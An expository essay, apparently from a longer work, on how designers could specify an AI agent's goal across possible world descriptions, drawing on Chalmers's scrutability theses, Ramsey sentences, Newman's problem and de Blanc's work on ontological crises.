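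A function may accept every hypothesis as an input and still lack a definite value for some of them. If a concept is vague, even a complete description of a scenario may not settle whether the concept applies. An empty target is a different case. In a scenario without phlogiston, "this room contains no phlogiston" is true, so a chemist who wanted to clear the room of it has already succeeded.

Centered worlds satisfy Plenitude only if there are enough possible worlds. Some philosophers think the fundamental laws of our world hold in every possible world. Nobody can know these laws a priori, so it is epistemically possible that the law of gravity is false, but on this view no possible world verifies this. An agent that assigns some probability to a universe of classical atoms would then have a hypothesis with no corresponding input. Fodor's theory of content left a similar gap. Chalmers thinks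 this view of laws is mistaken, but accepts that it makes the first construction controversial.

### Complete sentences as inputs

The second construction uses sentences instead of possible worlds. A sentence *d* is epistemically complete if it is epistemically possible and leaves no question open, meaning there is no sentence *s* for which "*d* and *s*" and "*d* and not *s*" are both epistemically possible. Epistemically complete sentences that imply each other describe the same scenario, and Chalmers identifies the scenario with the class of all the complete sentences that describe it. On this construction, a universe of classical atoms counts as a scenario whatever the truth about laws, because nobody can refute it by reasoning alone.

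No existing language could express every complete sentence, so Chalmers assumes an ideal one. It has a synonym for every invariant simple expression that anyone could use. An expression is invariant if competent speakers cannot differ over what they could know a priori with it. Most ordinary names are not invariant. Chalmers notes that "Bill Smith is William Smith" may be trivial for Smith's wife, who uses the names interchangeably, but news to a colleague who uses them in different settings.

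Plenitude then depends on two assumptions. The first is that every epistemically possible sentence a speaker could utter follows from some epistemically possible sentence of the ideal language. The second is that each such sentence of the ideal language can be extended to a complete one. Chalmers supports the second assumption with an argument that he does not present as a proof. If a sentence is true, adding enough further truths would complete it, because the world settles every other question too. We can know this a priori, so showing a priori that a sentence has no completion would also show that it is false. An epistemically possible sentence can't be shown false a priori, so any exception to the assumption would be one that no reasoner could ever discover.

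A second principle, Parsimony, requires that two scenarios that verify exactly the same sentences be the same scenario. For a goal mapping, this means the domain contains no duplicate inputs. The construction from sentences satisfies Parsimony automatically, but centered worlds don't. In a perfectly mirror-symmetrical world, centering on a person and centering on that person's mirror image give two centered worlds with the same description. This duplication is mostly harmless, since both people would apply the word "water" to the same kind of liquid.

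### Worlds of unlimited size

Some scenarios are infinitely large, so the ideal language must allow infinitely long sentences. Chalmers imagines κ independent entities, each with or without some simple property, where κ can be any infinite number. There are 2^κ ways to distribute the property, and describing one takes κ clauses. Many of these distributions may count as the same scenario because they differ only in which entity is which, but the number of scenarios still grows without limit as κ does. Nobody can rule out any value of κ a priori, so there is no longest description, and there are too many scenarios to form a set.

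This matters for goals because mathematicians normally define a function as a set of ordered pairs. No such set can contain a pair for every scenario, so a goal defined this way is always a partial function over the whole space of scenarios. If designers instead represent a goal by the set of scenarios in which it succeeds, every scenario too large to belong to the set counts as a failure for both that goal and its opposite. As with the diamond agent, a default that nobody chose would apply to all the new cases.

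One solution is to limit the size of descriptions. The smallest space that Chalmers considers allows only finite sentences and countably infinite conjunctions of them. He thinks these can express every sentence of English and probably describe the actual world in full, given the mathematical spaces and functions that current physics seems to use. Some distinct possibilities get the same description, but only when finite thinkers couldn't express the difference. For example, there are more functions from real numbers to real numbers than there are descriptions of this kind, so many functions must share one.

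The other solution, which Chalmers thinks goes deeper, is to treat the mapping as a rule. The rule "take any set and form the set that has it as its only member" works for every set, even though no set could contain all the results. Likewise, the rule "suppose this description is true and work out whether the tank holds water" applies to scenarios of any size. A goal mapping that covers every scenario would have to be a rule of this kind.

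### Features that nobody could conceive

Even the ideal language has terms only for what somebody could think about. Chalmers considers two possible worlds that are alike except at one point, where the first has a feature φ1 and the second has φ2. Both features are inconceivable, meaning that no possible neutral concept picks out either. Any neutral claim that is true of one world may then be true of the other, in which case the two have the same canonical description and verify the same sentences.

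Chalmers raises the case as a possible violation of Parsimony, though it depends on the controversial assumption that such features are possible. If they are, we could give up Parsimony or treat the two worlds as a single scenario, as the construction from sentences does automatically.

A goal mapping can have a value for the shared description, so it has no gap here, but it cannot return different values for the two worlds. In the earlier notation, *d*(*e*₁) = *d*(*e*₂), so *h* must return the same value for both even if *g* does not.

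Water shows how *g* could differ. Suppose the stuff in the first world's lakes has the underlying nature φ1, and the stuff in the second world's lakes has φ2. By Putnam's rule, "water" refers to φ1-stuff in the first world and φ2-stuff in the second. A neutral description can include only that the stuff has some nature that makes it flow, freeze and quench thirst. In both worlds, Oscar would judge that water is whatever shares the nature of the local samples.

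Oscar could usually act on this verdict. If a trader brought a barrel of φ2-stuff to the first world, a neutral description could include the difference in nature between the stuff in the barrel and the stuff in the lake, and Oscar would have reason to refuse the barrel. The loss appears when we score one whole world from the standpoint of the other. If we treat the second world as a counterfactual outcome for Oscar in the first, it should score 0 because its tanks hold no water. But its description is the same as that of the first world, where a full tank scores 1.

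The inability of neutral descriptions to distinguish these two worlds would be alarming if a great deal could depend on which feature was present, but the way Chalmers sets up the case limits what can. If φ1 caused pain and φ2 did not, or if they had different effects on anything we can describe, a neutral sentence about pain or about those effects would be true of only one world, and the descriptions would differ after all. The same holds for value, provided that "good" is a neutral term. The worlds can therefore differ only in the underlying nature of things, in a way that affects nothing a neutral term can express. A designer's goal depends on such a difference if the designer wants the tank to hold the very stuff that is in our lakes, whatever that is, but not if the designer wants something to drink.

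### Whether a neutral vocabulary exists

All of this assumes that neutral terms are enough to describe every scenario completely. Laura Schroeter objected in 2004 that they may not be, because physical things may have intrinsic features that no neutral description captures. Chalmers replies that if the truth of one of our sentences depends on such a feature, it is enough to state that some feature plays a certain role. He concedes that this may not be enough to evaluate worlds considered as counterfactual. His reply is enough for finding a goal's target, but scoring outcomes requires counterfactual evaluation, as the case of φ1 and φ2 illustrates.

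Schroeter also asked how we would recognize a neutral vocabulary if we had one. Chalmers points out that the obvious definition would be circular. On that definition, a neutral term behaves the same way whether we consider a world as actual or as counterfactual, but he uses neutral terms to define what it is for a world considered as actual to verify a sentence. He relies instead on our intuitive grasp of neutrality and on the Twin Earth test. That test can show that a term is not neutral, but failing to think of a Twin Earth story doesn't show that there isn't one. In 1750 nobody had told such a story about "water", and it would have been wrong to infer that the term was neutral. Some terms that seem neutral now may depend on our surroundings in ways we will recognize only once we have a later theory.

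The construction from sentences reduces this risk, since it requires only invariant terms. If there were too few of those as well, Chalmers would allow each thinker's own terms in the descriptions. Each thinker would then have a separate space of scenarios, and there would be no useful way to match one person's scenarios to another's. This would be a serious problem for goals, because the designers could not compare the inputs they had in mind with the agent's. The construction also uses neutral terms to define which scenario is actual, and Chalmers leaves open how to do without them.

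Sarah Sawyer's 2007 chapter *There Is No Viable Notion of Narrow Content* defends a broader thesis, stated in its title. The chapter appears opposite one by Gabriel Segal in *Contemporary Debates in Philosophy of Mind* (McLaughlin and Cohen 2023). A neutral term must have narrow content, because exact duplicates who are fully competent with it must mean the same thing by it. If Sawyer is right, there are no neutral terms, and we have no language in which to write the descriptions.

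Burge's arthritis case suggests how this could happen, since we can construct a similar case for any word for which a speaker relies on the community, including "friend" and "philosopher". Chalmers's test counts only fully competent speakers, and he excludes from canonical descriptions any word that a speaker uses with deference to others. This rules out such cases, but it leaves only words that the speaker has completely mastered, and it is not obvious that anyone has mastered enough words to describe a world.

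Scott Soames's 2005 objections are less of a threat to the procedure. Soames argues that the word "water" on Twin Earth has a different meaning from ours, so intuitions about what it refers to are irrelevant to our word. Chalmers answers that the procedure concerns what we should conclude, using our own word, if our lakes turn out to contain XYZ, not what the Twin Earth word refers to. The Twin Earth test for neutrality does compare two speakers' words, but its purpose is to detect a difference in meaning. Soames also denies that names and kind terms abbreviate descriptions such as "the actual watery stuff". The procedure doesn't require that they do, since it works without a definition.

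Others, including Block and Stalnaker, doubt that the step from description to verdict is a priori. They argue that when we infer "water is H2O" from a description of our surroundings, part of our justification comes from background knowledge of the world. For example, people have learned that what a substance is made of usually explains how it behaves. Someone who relied on this without noticing could go wrong in a world where it was false. Chalmers proposes adding any empirical information the inference needs to the description. The description of a world where composition explains nothing would then include that fact, and the reasoner would have to take it into account. He adds that even people who reject the a priori can use the procedure, because they can still ask what it would be rational to conclude if the description were true.

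### Changing a concept

Even if the designers accept a full set of verdicts today, they may later have good reasons to change some of them, and it is unclear why an agent should then be bound by the earlier ones. For example, the word "atom" originally meant something that cannot be cut. An early chemist might have said that if the smallest portions of carbon turned out to have parts, there would be no carbon atoms, but physicists kept using the word after they found the parts.

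According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Jackson, who defends a similar theory of meaning, holds that changing a judgment about a purely hypothetical case changes the meaning of the word. Discoveries don't force such a change, because the original judgment was already made on the supposition that they were true.

In a 2011 paper on W. V. Quine's attack on the idea of truth by meaning, Chalmers adds a test from probability theory for whether a word has changed its meaning. Suppose a rational person learns *E* and nothing else. As long as the sentence *S* keeps its meaning, the person's new probability for *S* should equal their old probability for *S* given *E*. If the chemist gave "there are carbon atoms" a probability of 0.1 supposing that the smallest portions of carbon have parts, but gives it 0.95 after learning that they do, then either the chemist was irrational at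 some point or "atom" has changed its meaning.

Many apparent revisions disappear under this test, because the chemist learned that the portions have parts, but also that they stay whole in chemical reactions and that each element has its own kind. If the chemist had considered all of this in advance, the first verdict might have been different. A canonical description includes all such information, so the relevant verdict is the one the chemist would have reached after considering it.

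A harder case is a speaker who accepts correction from a community that later changes its usage for good reasons. The usual reply is that the description should include the community, and that the speaker's willingness to defer helps determine the verdict. But a speaker can be willing to defer without having decided whose later usage should count, or how far into the future to defer.

Even if the reply is right about meaning, it may not give designers what they want. Jackson accepts that people can have good practical reasons to change what a word means, for example because its present meaning leaves hard cases open. If designers changed a word's meaning for such reasons, an agent that kept the original mapping would still pursue what they used to mean. The test can detect that the meaning has changed, but the designers still have to decide whether the agent's goal should change too.

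### The unlimited reasoner

All of these verdicts are the ones a reasoner without limits would reach. Chalmers counts a thought as a priori if some possible mental life could start from it and come to accept it justifiably without relying on experience. A counterexample to Fermat's last theorem is therefore epistemically impossible, and no scenario contains one, even though mathematicians took centuries to rule one out. The same standard applies to "if *D*, then the tank holds water", where *D* may be infinitely long.

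Kripke's objection about vastly enlarged brains concerned what their owners would say, whereas Chalmers's claim concerns what a person ought to conclude. In reply to another objection, he says there can be ideal norms for how a child should update beliefs even if the child cannot identify what a word refers to in every case. Appealing to norms avoids predicting the behavior of an imaginary brain, but it does not answer the skeptic's question of what makes these norms apply to the speaker rather than quus-like alternatives. Chalmers suggests that the norms may depend on the internal role of a mental state and on conscious experience, and acknowledges that nobody yet has a satisfactory theory.

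Whether the designers count carbon-14 as diamond could still depend on which facts about it they learned first. One might hope that the order would not matter to an ideal reasoner, who knows all of these facts. If it still mattered, neither answer would have the conclusive justification that the procedure requires, so it would be natural to say that the description leaves the case indeterminate.

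Chalmers notes that a partial description of a world is frequently enough to settle whether a thought is true, so actual agents can often manage with much less than a complete one. For example, a chemical analysis of the tank and the nearby lakes may show whether the tank holds water, and details about distant galaxies won't change the answer.

Building a whole space of scenarios for a limited reasoner is much harder. We could let a scenario be any collection of sentences that the reasoner cannot refute one at a time, but those sentences may obviously contradict one another. We could instead require that the reasoner be unable to refute any combination of them. But then, as Jens Christian Bjerring showed in work that Chalmers discusses, no scenario contains sentences that take a very long argument to refute, even though the reasoner cannot rule them out. Chalmers says that finding a construction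 that avoids both results is perhaps the biggest open problem in the study of such spaces. Until someone solves it, an agent that can do only a fixed amount of reasoning has no well-defined set of scenarios that matches what it can rule out.

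## Whether a small base vocabulary could describe every world

The ideal language of the epistemic construction has a word for nearly everything anyone could think about, and no designer could define all those words. A short list of basic terms that could describe any environment would be far more useful. With one, designers could fix the format of the goal mapping's inputs today and leave an agent to fill in the contents later. Chalmers (2012), in *Constructing the World*, argues that a short list is enough for the actual world. He calls a truth scrutable from a class of truths if ideal reasoning could work it out from them. A class from which all truths are scrutable is a scrutability base.

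### From Laplace's demon to a priori reasoning

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every item at one moment. If it could also analyze all these data, Laplace wrote, nothing would be uncertain to it. Chalmers lists several things this intellect, known as Laplace's demon, might still not know. If quantum mechanics is indeterministic, the present leaves several futures open. A demon that has never experienced colors may not know what it is like to see red, and complete physical information may not reveal that today is Tuesday. Chalmers therefore supposes that the demon also knows the distribution of matter over all of space and time, the principles that govern consciousness, and its own location.

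The resulting thesis, Inferential Scrutability, is that there is a compact class of truths (roughly, one that uses a small vocabulary) such that a demon who knew all of them would be in a position to know every truth. This thesis runs into paradoxes. If our world contains no demons, no demon could know that. The logician Frederick Fitch published another example of an unknowable truth in 1963. Suppose a lake held 4,112 fish on some day in 1750 and nobody ever finds out. Then "the lake held 4,112 fish and nobody ever knows it" is true, but nobody could know it, because knowing the first half would make the second half false.

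Conditional Scrutability avoids these paradoxes. The demon only has to know that *if* the truths in the class hold, then the lake held 4,112 fish and nobody ever knows it. It can know this from outside our world. A Priori Scrutability is stronger because it adds that the demon can know the conditional without relying on further evidence from experience.

A goal mapping needs the conditional form because its inputs are hypotheses that may be false. The a priori form would also keep an agent from carrying background assumptions from one world into another.

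None of these theses requires definitions, just as Oscar could judge what water is in each scenario without one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried in 1928 to define every concept in terms of a single relation, similarity between experiences, and later critics attacked the idea of defining ordinary words at all. Friedrich Waismann's objection, known as "open texture", is close to the designers' problem. He argued that we cannot foresee every possibility to which a word might apply, so every definition remains open to correction.

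Chalmers agrees that most words lack adequate definitions. His main example of applying a word without a definition comes from Edmund Gettier. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has sold the Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. The belief Smith inferred is justified and true, yet most readers judge that it isn't knowledge. They judge this from a description that doesn't contain the word "know", although philosophers have proposed definitions of knowledge with as many as fourteen clauses and still found counterexamples.

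Some words may have no single correct definition in the base vocabulary, only an endless series of longer and longer definitions. Each case would be classified correctly from some point in the series onward, but any one definition that designers wrote into an agent would get some cases wrong. They would do better to build an agent that can judge cases directly, if they knew how.

### What counts as small

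Chalmers measures the size of a vocabulary by counting families of expressions that share a subject matter, such as microphysics, logic or the qualities of experience. A class of truths is compact if it uses expressions from only a small number of families and contains no "trivializing mechanisms". He leaves "small" vague, but suggests that fewer than ten or so families would be ideal, twenty would be acceptable, and more than a hundred "would be pushing things". In practice the vocabulary should have few or no names such as "London", and no words such as "water", "kangaroo" or "table". Truths about these things should follow from more basic truths.

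Chalmers bans trivializing mechanisms, such as a code that stores every truth of English in the digits of one real number. All truths might then be scrutable from a single truth stating that number's value, which uses only the vocabulary of arithmetic. He does not try to define exactly what makes such a base trivial.

Designers have a practical reason to accept the ban. They couldn't interpret the number without the code, and the code would have to mention lakes, tanks and everything else it covers. AIXI's hypotheses have a similar defect. They are all programs in one small language, but that doesn't give designers a general rule for finding the diamonds in them.

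Compactness limits the number of families in a vocabulary, but each family may have infinitely many words. If describing all possible experiences took infinitely many words, those words would still count as one family. This is reasonable for a thesis about the structure of knowledge, but it means that a compact vocabulary may be too large for anyone to write down.

### Physics, experience, location and "that's all"

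Chalmers defends a four-part base called PQTI, after the initials of its parts. He and Frank Jackson used an earlier version in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (Chalmers and Jackson 2001), a reply to Block and Stalnaker.

| Part | Contents | Something that would be missing without it |
|---|---|---|
| P | physical truths on small and large scales, including laws | where the lakes are and what moves in them |
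| Q | truths about what conscious experiences are like, and the laws that connect them with physical states | what it is like to see red |
| T | a "that's all" truth | that there are no ghosts |
| I | indexical truths, about who "I" am and when "now" is | that it is now March |

To argue that a small base vocabulary is enough, Chalmers imagines a virtual-reality device called the Cosmoscope. *Review of David Chalmers's Constructing the World* (deRosset, 2015) describes its four functions. The device displays the matter and energy in any region of space and time at any scale. It can give its user an imaginative experience that feels just like any person's experience at any moment. It calculates what the laws of nature would produce from any physical setup the user specifies. It also tells the user where they are and what time it is.

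Suppose Oscar has a Cosmoscope and wants to know whether a sealed tank holds water. He can zoom in on the tank's contents and compare them with the contents of nearby lakes. If he doesn't understand what he sees, he can watch the chemists who later analyzed water and follow their reasoning. If nobody ever analyzed this tank, he can have the device calculate what an analysis would have shown. In general, a user can obtain any evidence that put someone in a position to know a truth, or that could have done so. Oscar needs to conclude only that if the world is as the device displays it, then the tank holds water, so he doesn't have to believe that the display is accurate.

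The Cosmoscope does not settle whether there are ghosts that are neither physical nor conscious. Chalmers therefore adds T, the claim that all positive truths follow a priori from P, Q and I. A positive truth is one that would stay true whatever was added to the world. If there were such ghosts, that would be a positive truth, since adding more things would not remove them. Their existence does not follow from P, Q and I, so an ideal reasoner can use T to conclude that there are none.

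deRosset grants that the Cosmoscope makes a plausible case that every truth anyone could be in a position to know is conditionally scrutable, but doubts the step to a priori scrutability. Suppose that "temperature" means whatever best plays a certain role, which includes making things feel hot. Physicists identify temperature in fluids with the average kinetic energy of molecules. But we can imagine a non-physical substance, caloric fluid, that comes between the moving molecules and their effects and plays the role better. It might collect around capsaicin, for example, and explain why hot sauce feels hot. P, Q and I contain no information about caloric fluid either way.

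T, the "that's all" clause, excludes ghosts but not caloric fluid. By definition, caloric fluid plays the temperature role better than molecular motion does, so adding enough of the right things to the world could make "there is caloric fluid" false. That means the claim is not positive, and neither is "the tallest person is male", which a sufficiently tall woman would falsify. Scientists dismiss caloric fluid because the simpler account is better, but it is unclear how the base justifies this preference a priori. Chalmers replies that PQTI describes a simple world. According to deRosset, a description that included caloric fluid and a revised "that's all" clause would also describe a fairly simple world.

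One possible repair is to list every conceivable substance that could count as caloric fluid and use T to deny that any of them exists. deRosset answers that a list can be complete without anyone being able to know a priori that it is. Designers who try to list every possible target of a goal have the same problem. If "water" means whatever best plays the water role, even a complete list of candidates does not let an agent identify water unless the agent knows the list is complete.

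The objection is only a limited problem for using a base to describe goals. deRosset allows that another version of T might work, and designers could specify in a description that nothing outside P affects the lakes. They would then rely on an assumption about the world, as chemists do.

### Worlds that might be actual

A Priori Scrutability concerns truths, so it guarantees a base only for the actual world. This guarantee is not enough, even though an agent will act only in the actual world. Designers who don't know the physics don't know which world is actual, so they don't know which vocabulary is a base for it. The agent must also choose what to do while several hypotheses remain open, so its goal needs a value under each of them.

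A goal written before the physics is known therefore needs a stronger thesis, Generalized Scrutability. Chalmers, in *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, defines it as the thesis that there is a compact class *C* of sentences such that, for every epistemically possible sentence *S*, some epistemically possible subclass of *C* implies *S* a priori. If *S* is "water is XYZ", for example, *C* must include a coherent description of surroundings that would imply that water is XYZ. The same small vocabulary has to work for every other hypothesis that reasoning alone cannot refute. Such a vocabulary could replace the ideal language, and Chalmers defines scenarios as classes of complete descriptions in such a base.

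In his slides *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*, Chalmers argues briefly and tentatively for the thesis. He writes that the narrower thesis about actual truths is "presumably" an instance of something more general. His example is that if our surroundings are like Twin Earth, water is XYZ. We can reach this verdict without evidence, so "we might generalize" from actual truths to all epistemic possibilities.

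The Twin Earth example supports only part of the conclusion. Twin Earth has different chemistry from Earth, but a description of it uses the same families of expressions for locations, motions, causes and experiences. The example gives no reason to expect that these families would be enough to describe a world whose physics doesn't involve things that have locations and move.

In *Primitive Concepts*, Chalmers accepts that a generalized base may need concepts that a base for our world can do without. He mentions "Eden", a world in which objects have simple, primitive colors of the kind that experience seems to present. Our world probably contains no such colors, so describing it doesn't require the concept of them, but describing Eden would. We already have this concept because our experience suggests it, but a world that requires a concept nobody has yet is a harder case for designers.

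### Whose physics

The "P" in PQTI stands for physics, and Chalmers's glossary defines microphysical truths as fundamental truths "in the language of a completed physics". A base in that language could have existed in 1750, as the function for "water" did, but nobody then could have written down its vocabulary.

The alternative is to write the base vocabulary in terms of the physics that designers have. A base written in 1750 would have left out most of what chemists and physicists later discovered, and one written today could prove inadequate in the same way. The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a similar dilemma about the doctrine that everything is physical. If "physical" refers to current physics, the doctrine is probably false, and if it refers to a future physics, nobody knows what the doctrine claims.

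Generalized Scrutability makes the difficulty worse, because each hypothesis about the fundamental laws has its own completed physics. A base that named the basic properties in every such physics would need an enormous vocabulary. The base could still count as compact, since all microphysical terms belong to one family, but the designers would have only a few of its terms.

### A particle without a name

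A small base vocabulary could cover unknown physics by describing what it does. In a comment on Wo's blog post *Basic Expressions*, Chalmers argued that terms such as "charge" and "spin" are implausible members of a base, because truths about them follow from other truths. He would include expressions for experience, logic, causes and laws, indexicals, and basic categories such as "object" and "property", and probably some mathematics. These form about six families of expressions, and people in 1750 already had many of the words.

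The tool is the Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which is also used to remove "hydrogen" from neutral descriptions. *From the Aufbau*, another set of slides, applies the method to electric charge. It first collects the theory's claims about charge: it is a quantity that can be positive or negative, things with opposite charges attract, and things with like charges repel. It then replaces the word "charge" with "the property that does all this". If the remaining words include terms from an older theory, the same method can remove them.

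The method also works for a particle that nobody has named. Imagine that physicists in some world eventually discover a type of particle, *k*, with these features:

1. Except at very short range, any two *k*-particles accelerate away from each other, at a rate that falls with the square of the distance.
2. Any three that come within a certain tiny distance of one another lock together, and by law they stay together unless something strikes them hard.
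3. Locked triples make up the stuff that fills the large hollows around here, flows, and causes a clear look and a wet feel.

Write *R*(*k*) for the conjunction of the three claims. Designers who had never heard of *k* could not have written *R*(*k*). They could have written the Ramsey sentence, which replaces the name with a variable:

∃*X* *R*(*X*)

In words, there is some type *X* whose members repel each other, lock into triples, and in that form make up the stuff in the hollows. The sentence uses only terms for number, distance, motion, law, cause, experience and "here". If Oscar supposes that it is true, he should conclude that water consists of locked triples of particles of that type. The tank is therefore full of water if

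∃*X* (*R*(*X*) and locked triples of type *X* fill the tank).

The third claim connects the particle with the local samples. A world might contain two types of particle that both fit the first two claims, for example because its laws treat them alike. If only one type makes up the stuff in the hollows, the third claim singles out that type, so a tank full of the other doesn't count. When a theory introduces several new types at once, the Ramsey sentence has a variable for each and describes how the types affect one another.

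The designers need an agent that can write a sentence like this one for whatever physics it discovers, using terms they have already defined. They don't have to anticipate the sentence itself. It is an open question whether those terms would still apply in the new world.

Distance is a good test, because an unforeseen physics might not include space among its basic ingredients. Chalmers prefers the view that spatial properties are whatever properties normally cause our spatial experiences. On that view, distances would exist in such a world as long as something in it caused experiences of distance in the right way, and the description of *k* could still be true. On a rival view, which he calls respectable, we grasp spatial properties directly. If nothing in the new physics had those properties, the first claim about *k* would be false, however much the world looked like ours. The designers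 would then need another description, and they might not have the terms for it.

### Newman's problem

A base vocabulary can't consist of logic alone, because purely logical descriptions fail for reasons the mathematician Max Newman explained in 1928. The appeal of using only logic is that it seems to apply everywhere, while "distance", "cause", "law" and other terms that depend on human experience might fail in a new world. Carnap ended up with a proposal of this kind and noticed the problem himself.

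A very small world shows what goes wrong. Suppose it contains just two experiences, and write *Sxy* for "*x* is similar to *y*". Each experience is similar to itself but not to the other. Chalmers gives Carnap's description of such a world, which in this notation is:

∃*x* ∃*y* (*Sxx* & *Syy* & ¬*Sxy* & ¬*Syx* & ∀*w* (*w* = *x* or *w* = *y*))

If we replace "similar", the last non-logical term, with a variable, the description becomes "there is *some* relation that each thing has to itself and not to the other." This is true of any two things, whether experiences, teacups or galaxies, because everything is identical to itself and not to anything else. The description now specifies only the number of objects.

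The same thing happens in larger worlds if we count any set of objects as a property and any set of ordered pairs as a relation. If a world fits a purely logical description, we can pair its objects one to one with those of any other collection of the same size, and give each object in the second collection the properties and relations of its partner. These artificial properties and relations form the same pattern, so the second collection fits the description too.

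If we replaced "accelerate", "cause" and "fill" in the description of *k* with variables, olive oil would satisfy the description as well as water does, provided there were enough objects. An agent could then achieve the goal of filling the tank without touching the tank, which would be absurd.

Carnap responded by allowing only natural relations and claiming that "natural" is a logical term, but few people accepted the claim. Chalmers replies that almost any non-logical vocabulary avoids the problem, so the base should include some. His version of a structural description allows terms for causes, laws and what is fundamental. Listing the members of an arbitrary set doesn't make them obey a law of repulsion, so the first claim about *k* is no longer true of teacups.

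This reply works only if "cause" and "law" apply to the worlds in question and mean more there than the existence of some pattern. Chalmers thinks they are basic concepts, but in his slides on primitive concepts he suggests that our grasp of them may be the hardest to explain. Philosophers who follow David Hume think that laws are only regularities in what happens. On their view, a description also needs terms for the things that regularly happen, and if those terms are purely logical, Newman's problem returns.

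### Properties alien to our world

Philosophers call a property alien if nothing in the actual world has it. The type *k* could involve alien properties. The Ramsey sentence would still describe what those properties do, but whether that description would be complete depends on what a property is.

Jonathan Schaffer discusses causal necessitarianism, the view that a property consists in its effects. On this view, part of what it is to be charge is to make like charges repel each other, so like charges could not attract. There could be alien laws, but only for alien properties. A complete account of what an alien property does would therefore identify the property.

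On the opposing view, each basic property also has an intrinsic nature, or quiddity, that underlies its effects. Two alien properties could then play the same role in two different worlds, and the same Ramsey sentence would describe both worlds. Ryan describes a related idea, which some physicalists accept, that there are "inscrutable properties" whose intrinsic nature nobody can work out. The drawback for a goal is the same as with inconceivable features, and it matters only to someone who cares about the hidden nature of the stuff in our lakes.

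Alien experiences create a more serious gap. Chalmers argues that reasoning from microphysical truths could never settle what it is like to see red, so he includes terms for experiences in the base. A Ramsey sentence can describe an experience's causes and effects but, on his view, not how it feels. If creatures in some world have a kind of experience that no human has had, a complete description of that world needs a word that human designers lack. The base can still be compact because all such words belong to one family.

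This could matter to a realistic goal, such as preventing suffering. If the unfamiliar experience made creatures flee and cry out, that would suggest it was bad for them. But if Chalmers is right that effects don't determine feeling, an experience with the same effects could feel quite different. An agent with only a causal description might then have no way to tell whether the goal applies. Materialists who think that physical truths settle what experiences are like would deny that this gap exists.

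Some worlds might also need a whole new family of expressions, for features that are not causal, spatial or experiential. Generalized Scrutability allows for some new families, as long as a small number of families covers all possible worlds. It is hard to see how anyone could check whether a small number is enough, because any family people think of can be added to the base, and the answer depends on the families they haven't thought of.

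### The base, the description and the derivation

Scrutability theses have the form "there is a compact class", so one could be true even if nobody could identify the class. Chalmers admits that it is unclear exactly what information the base must contain, and describes his aim as at least "a blueprint for a blueprint". But a designer needs the list of terms, including any that only unfamiliar worlds require.

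Designers and agents could use different base vocabularies. For example, the designers' might have two predicates, *F* and *G*, while the agent's has four, for things that are both *F* and *G*, only *F*, only *G*, or neither. An ideal reasoner who knew how the two vocabularies were related could translate any description from one into the other, but an agent whose concepts developed through training might have no record of that relation.

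Somebody must also supply a description of the environment. The Cosmoscope would provide one, but it is fictional, and a demon inside the universe that knew all of it would need a mind as complex as the universe. An agent has only its sensors and its internal model, and the model again raises Arbital's problem of unknown representation. If the model is a large array of numbers, the agent can't use the sentence about *k* until something establishes which numbers represent distances, which regularities count as laws, and which patterns represent experiences.

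The last requirement is that a reasoner can derive a verdict about the goal from the description. Stanley points out in *Constructing Meanings* how much reasoning power the theses assume. Kurt Gödel proved that no algorithm can list axioms that imply all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods. To make these truths scrutable, Chalmers imagines a reasoner that can check infinitely many numbers in parallel. Stanley argues that truths about the real numbers would require uncountably many parallel processes, and that truths about sets would involve checking more cases than any set can contain.

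Filling a tank seldom depends on truths of this kind, but much simpler reasoning can also be too hard. In the 1920s physicists had two versions of quantum mechanics, one using matrices and the other using waves, and Erwin Schrödinger proved that they were mathematically equivalent. Stanley uses this case to argue that Chalmers's theory of meaning overlooks real discoveries, since an ideal reasoner would have treated the two versions as equivalent from the start. A physicist with a goal stated in terms of waves and a model built from matrices would have needed Schrödinger's proof, or a workable approximation to it, to tell which states of the model achieved the goal.

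## Translating a utility function between finite world models

Schrödinger's proof let physicists convert a state of one model into a state of the other. An agent that learns a better model needs a similar conversion if its goal refers to states of the old model, and the two models may share no terms. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In one of his examples, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Like the diamond agent's goal, this goal depends on atoms, which the agent's next model may not include.

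De Blanc proposed using the structure of the two models to calculate a translation between them. The calculation uses no human concepts, so it doesn't need a base vocabulary or a programmer who understands the new model. He called the method ad hoc, suited to one class of models and impractical for large ones, and hoped others would improve on it.

### Finite state models

The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states, which the agent never observes directly. At each time step, the agent outputs a motor symbol, such as "move left". The model then enters a new state that depends on the previous state and the motor symbol, and produces a sensor symbol that depends only on the new state. Both the new state and the sensor symbol can be partly random.

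Two kinds of matrix describe such a model completely. Each motor symbol *x* has a transition matrix *T*ˣ, whose entry in row *i*, column *j* is the probability that *x* takes the model from state *j* to state *i*. The superscript *x* is a label, not an exponent. A single output matrix *A* gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. Every column in these matrices sums to 1.

The motor and sensor symbols belong to the agent's body, and de Blanc assumes that they never change. They are the only things that the old model, *O*₀, and the new model, *O*₁, are certain to share.

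### A map from new states to old ones

The programmers have given the agent a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each state of *O*₀. The agent now needs a number for each state of *O*₁. A translation map *φ* takes a new state and returns a probability distribution over old states. (It has nothing to do with Chalmers's features φ1 and φ2.) The new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

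(*U*∘*φ*)(*s*) = Σ *φ*(*r* | *s*) *U*(*r*), summed over all old states *r*.

If *φ* sends a new state to an old state worth 1 with probability 0.7, and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 0.7.

The map has to run from new states to old states, because a map in the other direction could leave some new states with no counterpart and so no utility.

### Choosing the map

De Blanc wanted *φ* to meet three conditions:

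1. It depends only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone labels their states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that relabeling the states of one turns it into the other, then *φ* is an isomorphism.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, *φ* is nearly an isomorphism.

The third condition is the useful one, because an agent has no reason to replace a model with an exact copy. He expects it to apply because both models resemble the same reality and should therefore resemble each other. This assumption is fair when the new model corrects a few details of the old one. It is weaker when the models make similar predictions in very different ways, as classical and quantum physics do for everyday objects.

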